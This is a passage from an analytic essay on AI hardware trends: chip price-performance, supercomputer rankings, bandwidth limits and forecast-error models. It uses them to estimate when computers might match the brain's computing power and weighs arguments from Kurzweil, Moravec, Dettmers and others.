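For a computer of fixed price, such as Kurzweil's $1,000 machine, the relevant measure is price-performance. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the combined speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, price-performance grew 49% a year, which gives the doubling time of 1.7 years. The record covers only twelve quarters, and the 90% confidence interval for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years. Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, a doubling time of twelve years, and then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell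 chips.

A longer comparison gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as fast on Epoch AI's measure. It therefore does about 37 times as much computing per dollar, which is 5.2 doublings in nine years. Price-performance can improve even when transistors get no cheaper, because designers find ways to get more arithmetic out of each transistor.

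The result also depends on who buys the chips. Google's TPU v6e chip offers about 2.6 times the average performance per dollar, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners rather than Nvidia, whose profit margin is higher.

Energy efficiency is the number of operations per second a computer performs for each watt of power. It matters most when the computer's power supply is limited, as in a robot. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) reports a rate for the best AI chips that doubles their efficiency about every 2.1 years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the efficiency of whole machines, including their cooling, improves by 34% a year and doubles every 2.4 years.

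Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, which they estimate is 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. They fitted trends to the 57 machines that ranked among the ten fastest when they started up. From one machine to the next, speed grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months, and power needs grew by a factor of 2.0 a year. The leader in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts. By November 2026, Epoch AI put the largest known AI data center at the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7.5 times Colossus's capacity twenty months earlier, while growth at the trend rate would have given a factor of 4.6.

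Government supercomputers have grown much more slowly in recent years. The TOP500 project has ranked the world's fastest machines since 1993, when the leader had a peak speed of 131 billion FLOP/s. The leader since June 2026 has been LineShine, a Chinese machine with a peak of 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The top peak speed has therefore doubled 24 times in 33 years, or once every sixteen months. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling time of 1.87 years for 1994 to 2023, which is hard to reconcile with those endpoints. The leader in 2018 had a peak of 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so doublings since then have been slower, at about 2.1 years each.

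The TOP500 list of November 2026 had the same top ten as the one in June. It had only 27 new machines, the fewest ever, and the combined speed of all 500 rose by 4.4% in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) quotes the project's explanation that growth has "shifted toward AI factories." The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is still doubling every nine months. Anyone who uses the TOP500 to track the world's largest computers now misses most of the growth.

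Training compute has grown fastest, by a factor of about five a year since 2020, because companies use larger machines and run them longer. Epoch AI finds that the time spent training a leading language model has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year, so the speed of the computing has grown by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Training compute is a total number of operations, so it belongs in a forecast like Cotra's and cannot be compared directly with a brain estimate in operations per second.

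### Cheaper computing and higher spending

A machine gets faster if each dollar buys more computing or if its owner spends more dollars:

speed = operations per second per dollar × dollars spent

In Pilz and colleagues' data, speed grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and hardware cost by a factor of 1.9, so each year a dollar bought about 1.3 times as much computing as the year before. Higher spending accounts for 70% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If budgets had stayed the same, speed would have doubled every two and a half years instead of every nine months.

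Pilz and colleagues divide the growth differently, into a 1.6-fold annual increase in the number of chips and a 1.6-fold annual increase in speed per chip. Technical progress therefore appears to account for half of the growth. But hardware costs rose faster than the number of chips, which implies that the cost per chip rose by nearly 20% a year. Some of the increase in speed per chip therefore came from buying more expensive chips.

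Growth in the computing used for training also comes mostly from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, so cheaper operations account for a factor of only about 1.4 in the fivefold annual growth in computing. Individual companies' budgets have grown just as quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

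Spending can grow faster than the economy only by taking a larger share of it. If the trends of Pilz and colleagues continue, the leading AI supercomputer will cost $200 billion in 2030. Ten more years of growth at 1.9 times a year would bring the price of one machine to more than $100 trillion, roughly what the world now produces in a year. Growth in spending must slow long before then. Total capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks faster growth in chip production would require dramatic economic changes.

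The computing power used by a single company or training run can grow faster than the world's total for a while by taking a larger share of the available chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out that this cannot continue indefinitely.

Once budgets grow no faster than the economy, at perhaps 3% a year, the largest machines will improve only slightly faster than price-performance. Their computing power would then double about every 1.6 years using Epoch AI's figure for chips, or every 2.3 years using the figure implied by the costs of whole machines. A forecaster who extends the nine-month doubling time for decades assumes that spending will keep rising and that technology will keep improving.

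### A $1,000 computer or the largest machine

The price of the computer a forecast assumes also determines its starting point. Moravec noted in 1998 that the largest supercomputers were already within a factor of 100 of his estimate of the brain's computing power and would pass it within a decade. He still based his forecast on a $1,000 computer, and arrived at the 2020s, because he thought nobody would use a supercomputer to imitate one person. Supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and could do scientific calculations that nothing else could, while millions of real people were available for far less. He therefore expected that AI researchers would have to wait until the necessary computing power became cheap.

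Grace thought $1,000 was far too low. She estimated that a computer that lasted three years and could replace a worker paid $50 an hour would be worth about $1 million. This assumes the machine works most of the day and night, since a person working 40 hours a week would earn only about $310,000 in that time. Even at 40 hours a week, a $1,000 machine would cost 16 cents an hour, hundreds of times less than the work is worth, so somebody would have bought a more expensive one long before. Grace estimated in 2015 that computing was getting ten times cheaper every four years. At that rate, her $1 million threshold brings the date forward by about twelve years.

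A small budget can buy the same computing as a large one after a delay equal to the number of doublings between the two budgets multiplied by the doubling time of price-performance. The table assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of computing at any scale.

| Larger budget compared with $1,000 | Doublings | Delay if price-performance doubles every year | Delay if it doubles every 1.7 years |
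|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, Grace's threshold | 10 | 10 years | 17 years |
| $20 million, a supercomputer in 1998 | 14.3 | 14 years | 24 years |
| $7 billion, Colossus in 2025 | 22.7 | 23 years | 39 years |

When Moravec wrote, he thought computers were doubling in speed every year, so his choice of growth rate delayed the forecast date by about fourteen years. The same choice matters far more now because the largest machines have become so expensive. Each year in which their cost grows by a factor of 1.9 adds 0.9 doublings to the difference, or about a year and a half of delay.

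The right starting point for a forecast depends on the event being forecast. The first human-level AI is likely to run on whatever its developer can afford, whereas humanlike robots can become widespread only if the machines are cheap. Moravec's argument is good for the robots but weak for the first AI. He expected robots to learn from supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as their own computers, with manufacturers copying the results into every robot they sold. If one expensive machine can train millions of cheap ones, its owner has a good reason to use it for AI.

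### Peak speed, LINPACK and HPCG

The same computer can also have very different speeds, depending on how speed is measured. Its peak speed is what it would reach if every arithmetic circuit were always busy. LINPACK, the test behind the TOP500 ranking, measures speed on dense matrix arithmetic, which uses large grids of numbers with few zeros. The processors can use each number they fetch many times, so they spend little time waiting for data. HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient) uses grids that are mostly zeros. It does little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so memory and communication between processors limit its speed.

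LineShine reaches 80% of its peak speed on LINPACK and less than 1% on HPCG. The table combines the scores in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) with results from a third test, which lets computers use less precise numbers for much of the work. Speeds are in petaflops, or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

| Machine | LINPACK | HPCG | HPCG as a share of LINPACK | Mixed-precision test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% | 7,920 |
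| El Capitan (US) | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0% | 16,700 |
| Frontier (US) | 1,353 | 14.1 | 1.0% | 11,400 |
| Aurora (US) | 1,012 | 5.6 | 0.6% | 11,600 |
| CHIE-4 (Japan) | 135 | 3.8 | 2.8% | 3,300 |

A supercomputer's ranking depends on the test. Japan's Fugaku is ninth on LINPACK but third on HPCG, where it reaches 16 petaflops, nearly three times Aurora's score. Starting from LineShine's HPCG score instead of its LINPACK score widens the gap to the brain's computing power by a factor of 100, or 6.6 doublings. That delays the forecast date by 13 years if computing speed doubles every two years, or 20 years if it doubles every three.

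### Dettmers's bandwidth argument

Dettmers chose HPCG because he thought LINPACK had become a poor guide to practical work. His main concern was bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry each second. When many processors train one neural network, each calculates adjustments to the network's weights from its own share of the data, and the processors must combine these adjustments before continuing. If the connections are slow, adding processors eventually makes training slower. Dettmers wrote that some machines on the TOP500 would run deep learning more slowly than a desktop computer.

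He based his slowest doubling time, three years, on network bandwidth, and he described memory bandwidth as almost static. He argued that processors were already spending more time moving data than calculating, so faster arithmetic would help little and useful speed would grow only as fast as the connections. He also mentioned that Tianhe-2 ran at only a third of its capacity, but he attributed that to electricity costs and a lack of software for its unusual hardware, neither of which involves bandwidth.

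Later data support his claim that arithmetic improves faster than memory. Asterisk reports that over twenty years, peak arithmetic speed grew 90,000-fold and the bandwidth of standard memory only 30-fold. These figures imply doubling times of 1.2 and 4.1 years. The article also gives a formula that shows where waiting enters the calculation:

training compute = training time × number of processors × peak speed × utilisation

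Utilisation is the share of time processors spend calculating, and the article puts it at 30% to 75%. In one scenario, memory bandwidth limits the growth of training compute to threefold by 2030 and seventeenfold by 2040. The article compares this to waiting until 2040 for GPT-5.

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year. This is strong evidence against Dettmers's growth rate, because training compute counts the operations done during training, not the time processors spend waiting. At Dettmers's rate, useful speed would double every three years, or grow by 26% a year. After allowing for longer training runs, useful speed has grown by a factor of about 3.6 a year.

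Poor bandwidth wastes computing power, as Dettmers argued, but the wasted share need not grow. Pilz and colleagues assume 40% utilisation for large training runs. Losing 60% of peak speed sets computing power back by 1.3 doublings once, and it slows growth only if the lost share keeps increasing. Engineers can prevent that by, for example, stacking memory in layers with many more connections to the processor, or rewriting programs to fetch data less often. FlashAttention, which uses the second method, made training GPT-2 three times as fast.

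Progress has been faster than Dettmers feared, even on HPCG, the test he prefers. The best score rose from Tianhe-2's 0.58 petaflops in 2015 to LineShine's 22 petaflops in 2026, doubling every 2.1 years. This is closer to his middle assumption of 1.8 years than to his slowest.

### Number formats

Computers store each number in a fixed count of binary digits, or bits. LINPACK and HPCG use 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations often need. Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers, which use less memory and need smaller circuits. Between 2019 and 2025, AI training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, and partly to 8-bit ones.

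Headline speeds can be misleading because they depend on the precision of the numbers used. Lux, an American supercomputer that joined the TOP500 in November 2026, can do 317 petaflops with 64-bit numbers, 20,000 with 8-bit numbers and 40,000 with 4-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). The 4-bit figure is 126 times the 64-bit figure. If a forecaster used the 64-bit figure at the start of a decade and the 4-bit figure at the end, computing speed would seem to have doubled every 17 months, even if engineers had made no progress.

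One solution is to use a single number format, as Pilz and colleagues do for their main result. They found that the leading companies' machines became 2.7 times as fast each year in 16-bit arithmetic, or 3.0 times when counting whichever format was fastest at the time. Epoch AI instead multiplies the number of operations by the bits in each number when it calculates price-performance. On that measure, Lux's 8-bit and 4-bit speeds are equal, and both are about eight times its 64-bit speed.

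The number format also has to suit the brain estimate. Dettmers modelled neurons as convolutional networks, which can run on low-precision numbers, but compared them with HPCG, a 64-bit test that does little arithmetic for each number it fetches. El Capitan is about 960 times as fast on the mixed-precision test as on HPCG, a difference of nearly ten doublings, or about thirty years at his slowest growth rate. The mixed-precision score is probably too high for this purpose, because it also comes from dense matrix arithmetic, but HPCG is a very pessimistic choice for a program that consists mostly of convolutions.

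### The same gap at different rates

The starting point and the growth rate must describe the same kind of computer. Someone who starts from a $1,000 machine but uses the nine-month doubling time of AI supercomputers assumes that the $1,000 budget will grow by a factor of 1.9 each year.

The table uses a gap of five orders of magnitude, or 16.6 doublings, in every row. Kurzweil's 2005 brain estimate and Dettmers's differ by the same amount, so the last column shows how far their disagreement would move the date at each growth rate. The row for training compute applies to a gap in total operations. The row for price-performance gives 28 years, with a confidence interval of 23 to 38 years.

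| Measure | Doubling time | Source | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train the largest language models | 5.2 months | Epoch AI | 7 |
| Speed of the largest AI supercomputers | 9 months | Pilz and colleagues | 12 |
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.7 years | Epoch AI | 28 |
| Transistors per chip | 2 years | Asterisk | 33 |
| Energy efficiency of leading AI chips | 2.1 years | Rahman | 35 |
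| Peak speed of the fastest TOP500 machine, 2018 to 2026 | 2.1 years | TOP500 | 35 |
| Best HPCG score, 2015 to 2026 | 2.1 years | Dettmers and TOP500 | 35 |
| Speed of a single AI chip, 16-bit | 2.3 years | Rahman | 38 |
| Energy efficiency of whole AI supercomputers | 2.4 years | Pilz and colleagues | 40 |
| Speed of the largest AI supercomputers on a constant budget | 2.5 years | Calculated from Pilz and colleagues | 42 |
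| Network bandwidth | 3 years | Dettmers | 50 |
| Bandwidth of standard memory | 4.1 years | Asterisk | 68 |

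## Whether the growth of computing will last

A forecast based on a growth rate assumes that the rate will hold until the gap closes, but some rates were measured over much shorter periods. Epoch AI's price-performance figure covers three years of chip sales, and a forecaster who uses it to estimate when a gap of five orders of magnitude will close has to extend it for 28 years.

### The law of accelerating returns

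Kurzweil argues that growth will last because engineers keep replacing the technology behind it. Any one way of building computers follows an S-curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off as the method reaches its limits. Engineers then switch to another method. He counts five methods since the US census of 1890: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. He also expects progress to speed up because people use each generation of machines to design the next, and he calls this the law of accelerating returns. His main evidence is the doubling time of computing per dollar, which had shrunk to one year by 2001.

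Longer records support his claim for the twentieth century. Nordhaus (2007) and Nagy and colleagues (2011) found that computers had improved faster than exponentially over long periods. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, infer from this that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over fifty years or less.

Since 2005 the doubling time has grown longer instead of shorter. According to Kurzweil's fitted formula, the computing power a dollar buys should have grown nearly 800-fold between 2016 and 2025, doubling every eleven months. By Epoch AI's measure, the computing power per dollar of Nvidia's chips grew 37-fold over those years, doubling every 1.7 years. Nvidia's profit margin may explain some of the shortfall, but a twentyfold gap is too large for margins alone to explain.

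Kurzweil's yearly doubling depended on circuits getting faster as well as smaller. Clock speeds have been flat since 2004, which explains much of the slowdown.

Kurzweil also predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional chips would take over. Transistor counts were still doubling after that date. Stacked layers are common in memory chips, but stacking has brought modest gains in processors so far. According to Asterisk, two-layer processors released in 2021 raised transistor density by 40%, which is about half a doubling.

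### The S-curve objection

The physicist Theodore Modis thinks that the whole exponential is part of one larger S-curve. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, argues that this is true of every exponential that describes a real growth process. The standard S-curve, called the logistic, has a growth rate that falls as the quantity approaches its ceiling:

growth rate = initial rate × (1 − current level ÷ ceiling)

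Modis calculates that what Kurzweil calls the "knee" of the curve, the stage at which growth begins to look explosive, can come no later than about 13% of the way to the ceiling. By then the S-curve is 13% below the exponential it started from, and the two are visibly separating. Growth from 13% to 100% is a factor of 7.7, so Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, puts the growth remaining after the knee at about one order of magnitude. If computing were at its knee today, it would never come near the levels Kurzweil needs for a singularity.

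Modis gives a good reason to expect a ceiling but no way to locate it. An exponential has no knee, although on an ordinary graph it seems to shoot upwards near the right-hand edge, whichever years the graph covers. Someone who drew the graph in 1970 would have seen a knee at 1970 and expected only another tenfold improvement, but on Kurzweil's fit, computing per dollar grew about two-million-fold by 2000. The early part of an S-curve also gives almost no information about its ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than at the start, too little to detect in price data.

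Modis says that if change in general had kept accelerating exponentially, 2025 would have brought more milestone events than the entire twentieth century. It is hard to argue that it did, although the result depends on what counts as a milestone. This counts against Kurzweil's wider claim about the pace of history, but not against growth in computing.

In 2001, Kurzweil accepted that Moore's law is an S-curve. When the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether he had picked data points to fit his curves, Kurzweil answered that adding more machines to the data makes the trends clearer and shows a cascade of S-curves, one for each technology. He acknowledged that matter and energy ultimately limit computing, but did not expect it to approach that limit this century.

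His argument depends on the next technology being ready in time. Engineers have switched technologies four times, which is a small sample, and the law doesn't determine when the next switch will come. If a replacement for silicon arrives twenty years after silicon stops improving, the curve might still look smooth on a graph covering two centuries, but a forecast made before the pause would be off by twenty years.

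### How forecast errors grow with time

Farmer and Lafond measured how far off such extrapolations usually are. They collected prices for 66 technologies, from milk to DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. For each past year, they estimated the trend from the five yearly changes before it, forecast later prices, and compared the forecasts with the actual prices. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, looking up to twenty years ahead.

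They model the logarithm of the price, y, as a random walk with drift:

y this year = y last year + μ + n

Here μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock. In an ordinary straight-line fit, a bad year is a temporary departure from the line. In a random walk, a bad year raises the price permanently, because later changes start from the new level. The shocks therefore accumulate, and the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is

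K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, μ. The term τ represents the accumulated shocks. The term τ²/m represents the error in the estimate of μ, which matters more the longer the forecast. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record, and the second is larger in longer forecasts. The factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) allows for K also being an estimate, and is close to 1 unless the record is very short. With three yearly changes the factor is infinite, so the method needs more than three.

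The squared errors in the real data were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because good years tend to follow good years and bad years follow bad ones. Farmer and Lafond added a term θ for this tendency and found that a value of 0.63 matched the errors well. For a long record, the squared error becomes

K² × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] ÷ (1 + θ²)

The transistor data cover 38 years, with μ = −0.50 (a price fall of about 39% in a typical year) and K = 0.24. The data on DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, cover 37 years, with μ = −0.45 and K = 0.38. The table applies the second formula to both.

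| Technology and forecast period | Central forecast: cheaper by a factor of | Typical error (one standard deviation) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors, 10 years | 150 | 3.2-fold | 15 to 1,500 |
| Transistors, 30 years | 3.3 million | 11-fold | 26,000 to 410 million |
| DRAM, 10 years | 90 | 6.2-fold | 2 to 3,500 |
| DRAM, 30 years | 730,000 | 47-fold | 330 to 1.6 billion |

Given these errors, a transistor price that the trend predicts for ten years from now would arrive after about 6.5 to 16 years, and one predicted for thirty years from now would arrive after about 22 to 43. If the record is shorter, with nine yearly changes instead of 37, the typical error over thirty years rises from 11-fold to 39-fold.

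These ranges are probably too narrow. Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts of up to twenty years, and in those longer than eleven years there was some evidence that progress was slower than predicted. The model also assumes that μ never changes. Asterisk's figures show the cost per transistor falling until 2011 and then rising. At the average rate in Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost would have fallen about 400-fold over the next twelve years. Under the model, no fall at all would be more than four standard deviations from the forecast, which is practically impossible. The two sets of figures may not measure quite the same cost, but that is unlikely to account for a factor of 400.

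Predicting costs from production instead of time does not help much. This approach, called Wright's law, assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the two methods usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount. So if both give the same date for hardware parity, their agreement is weak evidence that the date is right.

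### Physical and economic limits

One limit on the growth of computing is how small transistors can get. Smaller transistors need less energy to switch on or off, and if that energy gets close to the energy of random heat motion, they will switch by themselves. A 2023 article in Asterisk cites an estimate that this happens when the gate, the part that controls the current, is 4 to 5 nanometres long, and predicts that chipmakers will reach that length by 2030. Other materials may allow smaller transistors. A team at Tsinghua University reported a 0.34-nanometre transistor made from graphene and molybdenum disulfide, but making one in a laboratory is much easier than making hundreds of billions on a chip.

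Manufacturing sets another limit at about the same time. Chipmakers project patterns onto silicon with ultraviolet light, which cannot produce details much smaller than half its wavelength. To make smaller details, they have moved to shorter wavelengths at enormous cost. X-rays have even shorter wavelengths, but they scatter electrons, which blurs the pattern. Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry's technology roadmap, expected the ultraviolet method to reach its limits around 2029. If factory costs keep climbing, price-performance could stop improving before chips reach their physical limits.

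Asterisk estimates how much designers could gain without shrinking transistors. Stacking and denser packaging might give a factor of ten by 2030 and perhaps another ten in the 2030s. Chips specialised for one task might give another factor of up to ten. Together these gains could reach a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings, though chipmakers have already used some of these since 2023. Replacing transistors with switches that use light, or with memristors, whose resistance depends on the charge that has passed through them, could add nothing or a further factor of five to 1,000.

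The article's forecasts for a single chip look too optimistic. Even its pessimistic scenario has peak speed growing 100-fold between 2022 and 2030 before it stops. That is 78% a year, while Rahman measured 36% a year for 16-bit arithmetic. At 36% a year, speed would grow only about 12-fold in eight years.

Energy efficiency has much more room to improve in principle. Walsh says that the number of computations per joule has doubled every 19 months since the 1950s, though for the best AI chips it now doubles about every 25 months. If adding two numbers takes 20 femtojoules and erases 32 bits, it uses about 200,000 times Landauer's minimum for erasing those bits. If efficiency keeps doubling every 25 months, engineers would reach that minimum in 37 years.

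Landauer's limit is a serious obstacle to Kurzweil's singularity, though not to matching a brain. Even if each calculation erases just one bit, the $1,000 machine he needs, which performs 10²⁶ calculations per second, would use at least 300 kilowatts. The billion machines that he expects the world to buy in a year would need 300 terawatts, more than 80 times the world's present electricity output. Only computers that avoid erasing information could use less power than this, and nobody builds them at scale.

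Moving data is a more immediate problem than arithmetic. Dettmers points out that a processor's larger memory caches are slower than the small ones next to its arithmetic circuits, although they use the same technology, because signals must travel further. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but do much less to shorten these distances, so designers now give most of a chip's area to memory. He says that designers could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ operations per second, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

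Stacked memory, known as HBM, moves data faster than ordinary DRAM but costs $120 a gigabyte, according to Asterisk, compared with about $3. Heat also limits the stack, perhaps to about twelve layers. Hot memory loses data sooner, so it has to refresh the data more often, which produces more heat. A shortage of memory would raise prices until manufacturers expanded. If it doubled the price of AI computers, a fixed budget would buy half as much computing. That would put it one doubling behind, or 1.7 years on Epoch AI's trend, until prices came down again.

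Electricity limits the largest machines first. If their power needs kept doubling every year from Colossus's 300 megawatts in 2025, the leading machine would need about 10 gigawatts in 2030 and more than the world's present electricity output before 2040. Once the power supply stops growing, the leading machines can get faster only by becoming more efficient. If efficiency kept improving at the rate Pilz and colleagues found, their speed would then double every 2.4 years instead of every nine months.

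### Dettmers and Fu on how much chips can still improve

Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, claims that GPUs, the chips that run most AI, have almost stopped improving. He thinks their performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have added features that each give a one-time gain. These include 16-bit arithmetic, circuits specialised for matrix multiplication, stacked memory, and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He expects that in 2026 or 2027 engineers will run out of better ways to connect chips within a rack or data center.

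He also argues that AI has diminishing returns, so steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. While GPUs improved exponentially, developers got those resources at roughly constant cost. If GPUs stop improving, costs must grow exponentially, which he expects to become physically infeasible in one or two years.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic speed, and that inference (running a finished model) often uses less than 10%. He also points out that developers trained the models of 2025 on older hardware, so the effect of the newest clusters had yet to appear. Together AI sells computing and has an interest in this conclusion, but Fu's figure for training is lower than the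 30% to 75% that Asterisk gives, so the gap between peak and useful speed may be widening.

The two positions are compatible. Dettmers describes how fast chips can become, and Fu describes how much of that speed programs use. Better software can recover the unused speed only once. Raising utilisation from 20% to 60% in training would give 1.6 doublings, equal to 2.7 years of growth in price-performance. Raising it from 5% to 50% in inference would give 3.3 doublings, or 5.6 years.

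Evidence from 2026 supports Fu's point about waste. The Context's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) reports measurements by the research firm SemiAnalysis of a newly released language model running on Nvidia's B200 chip. Output per megawatt rose from about 300,000 tokens (the word fragments that such models produce) a second at release to nearly 500,000 by 5 June. The hardware had not changed, so the whole 1.7-fold gain came from software. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* reports a more extreme case, in which programmers took 26 days to make AMD's MI355X run a model 110 times as fast. That gain mostly reflects how slow the first version was, at about 20 tokens a second per chip, rather than how much a well-tuned program could still improve. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes how monitoring a large group of GPUs revealed inefficiencies that the operators had missed.

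The evidence on chips is mixed. Price-performance jumped when Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived, long after Dettmers's supposed peak, and a forum summary on SemiWiki puts the MI355X at up to ten times the speed of the earlier MI300X on one model. But software may account for part of that speedup, and price-performance had grown very little just before Blackwell, which fits a pattern of occasional jumps. The Context also reports that B200 machines reach their limits sooner than systems that link more chips closely. This fits Dettmers's view that the remaining hardware gains come from connecting chips, but it does not show that those gains are about to end.

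Dettmers's list of one-time features looks a lot like Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves on a smaller scale. Each feature gave a quick gain and levelled off, and another followed. The disagreement is about whether more will come. Dettmers has a strong case on number formats, since a 4-bit format can be halved only twice before it reaches a single bit. For the other features, he argues from not being able to see what comes next, which has been a poor way to predict progress in computing. The notes to PodRocket's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, an episode in which he and Fu discuss the question, suggest watching for more varied hardware, smaller specialised models and new model designs in 2026. Those could all make AI cheaper without a faster GPU.

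### What a slowdown does to the date

A slowdown delays hardware parity more if more of the gap remains when it begins. If the growth rate halves in 2030, the time remaining after 2030 doubles. The table starts in 2026 with a doubling time of 1.7 years. Its last column assumes that growth continues at that rate for three more orders of magnitude and then stops. Asterisk gives roughly that much room for growth without a new kind of switch.

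| Gap in 2026 (orders of magnitude) | Growth continues | Growth rate halves in 2030 | Growth stops after three orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2032 | 2033 | 2032 |
| 2 | 2037 | 2045 | 2037 |
| 4 | 2049 | 2067 | Never by this route |
| 5 | 2054 | 2078 | Never by this route |

Parity can become impossible even if computers never stop improving. Walsh describes an AI that improves itself forever but gains half as much each time, so it never exceeds double its original intelligence. Computing could follow the same pattern. A doubling time of 1.7 years means growth of 0.18 orders of magnitude a year. If that rate shrank by 10% every year, computers would keep improving indefinitely, but the total improvement would never exceed 1.8 orders of magnitude.

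A forecaster who thinks the growth of computing may hit a ceiling has to assign some probability to computers never matching the brain. Suppose the gap between computers and the brain is 5 ± 2 orders of magnitude and computing has room to grow by 7 ± 2, both normally distributed and independent. Then there is a 24% chance that growth ends before computers match the brain. If the room is 3 ± 2, the chance is 76%. Farmer and Lafond's ranges leave out this possibility because they are based on a random walk with constant drift, which has no ceiling.

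As in Sandberg's simulation, the possibility of never reaching parity also delays the date by which parity is as likely as not. If 24% of scenarios never reach parity, that date comes only when 66% of the scenarios that do reach it have done so.

A forecast of "never" applies only to a machine of a particular price. If a $1,000 computer starts five orders of magnitude short of the brain's computing power and improves by three, it ends up 100 times too slow. At the same price-performance, a $100,000 computer would match the brain.

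## From brain-level hardware to human-level AI: software and training

A computer as fast as a brain still needs a program that makes it behave intelligently. Moravec and Kurzweil each had a reason to expect that program to follow soon after the hardware, and both reasons have weaknesses.

### Where the software would come from

Moravec based his reasoning on the history of AI, noting in his 1998 paper on when hardware would match the brain that a typical AI program had only about one million instructions per second to work with from the 1960s until about 1990. Computers improved enormously in that time, but researchers used the improvement to move from big shared machines to cheap ones of their own, and AI advanced slowly. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching about 500 million instructions per second by 1998, and machines began to read text, recognise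 speech and drive across the country.

This is good evidence that AI had been short of computing power, but it doesn't show that AI will match people when computers match the brain. An earlier forecast of Moravec's failed at that step. As the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Moravec estimated in his 1988 book that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, and he expected supercomputers of that speed, and strong AI, by about 2010. Yudkowsky dates the hardware to 2008, but Japan's Earth Simulator had already reached 3.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2002. Carlsmith gives the book's estimate as 10¹⁴, which the fastest machine of 2008 also far exceeded. By either estimate, the hardware arrived before 2010 without producing human-level AI.

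Kurzweil expected engineers to copy the software from the brain. Scanners were improving exponentially, and in 2005 he argued that within two decades they would be precise enough to show how each region works. He predicted that engineers would model the regions one by one, as a few had already done for parts of the hearing system and the cerebellum, and would have a human-level AI by 2029. The roundworm is a reason for caution, since even a complete map of its neurons had not been enough to produce a realistic simulation.

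Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed this step in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article for MIT Technology Review. They thought that software as capable as a person would require a scientific understanding of human thought, which does not improve on a schedule the way chips do. They argued that research into a complicated natural system tends to get harder as it goes deeper, because each discovery reveals more special cases that need their own theories. Because of this "complexity brake", as they called it, they expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

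Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen and Greaves supposed, because it has to fit in the genome. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which describe the brain. He concluded that the brain's trillions of connections must come from a much smaller set of patterns, repeated many times. He also denied that software improves slowly, citing a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of 1,000 in that 43-million-fold gain, and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

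The genome argument limits how long the description of a newborn brain can be, but a short program can still be very hard to find. The newborn also needs decades of experience before it can do an adult's work. The progress in planning was real, equivalent to halving the computing needed about once a year. But planning problems have a precise definition and a right answer, so researchers can tell at once whether a new method is faster. In 2011 nobody had a comparable test for general intelligence.

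Neither side foresaw where most of the software would come from. Developers built today's language models by training large neural networks on text, with little help from brain scans or a theory of human thought. The complexity brake is a weaker objection when developers can build software without understanding it. However, training takes a great deal of computing, which a date for hardware parity doesn't account for.

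### From running speed to training compute

Training a neural network means running it on a huge number of examples and adjusting its parameters a little each time. Training compute is a total, not a speed, so it has to be compared with all the computation a brain does while it learns.

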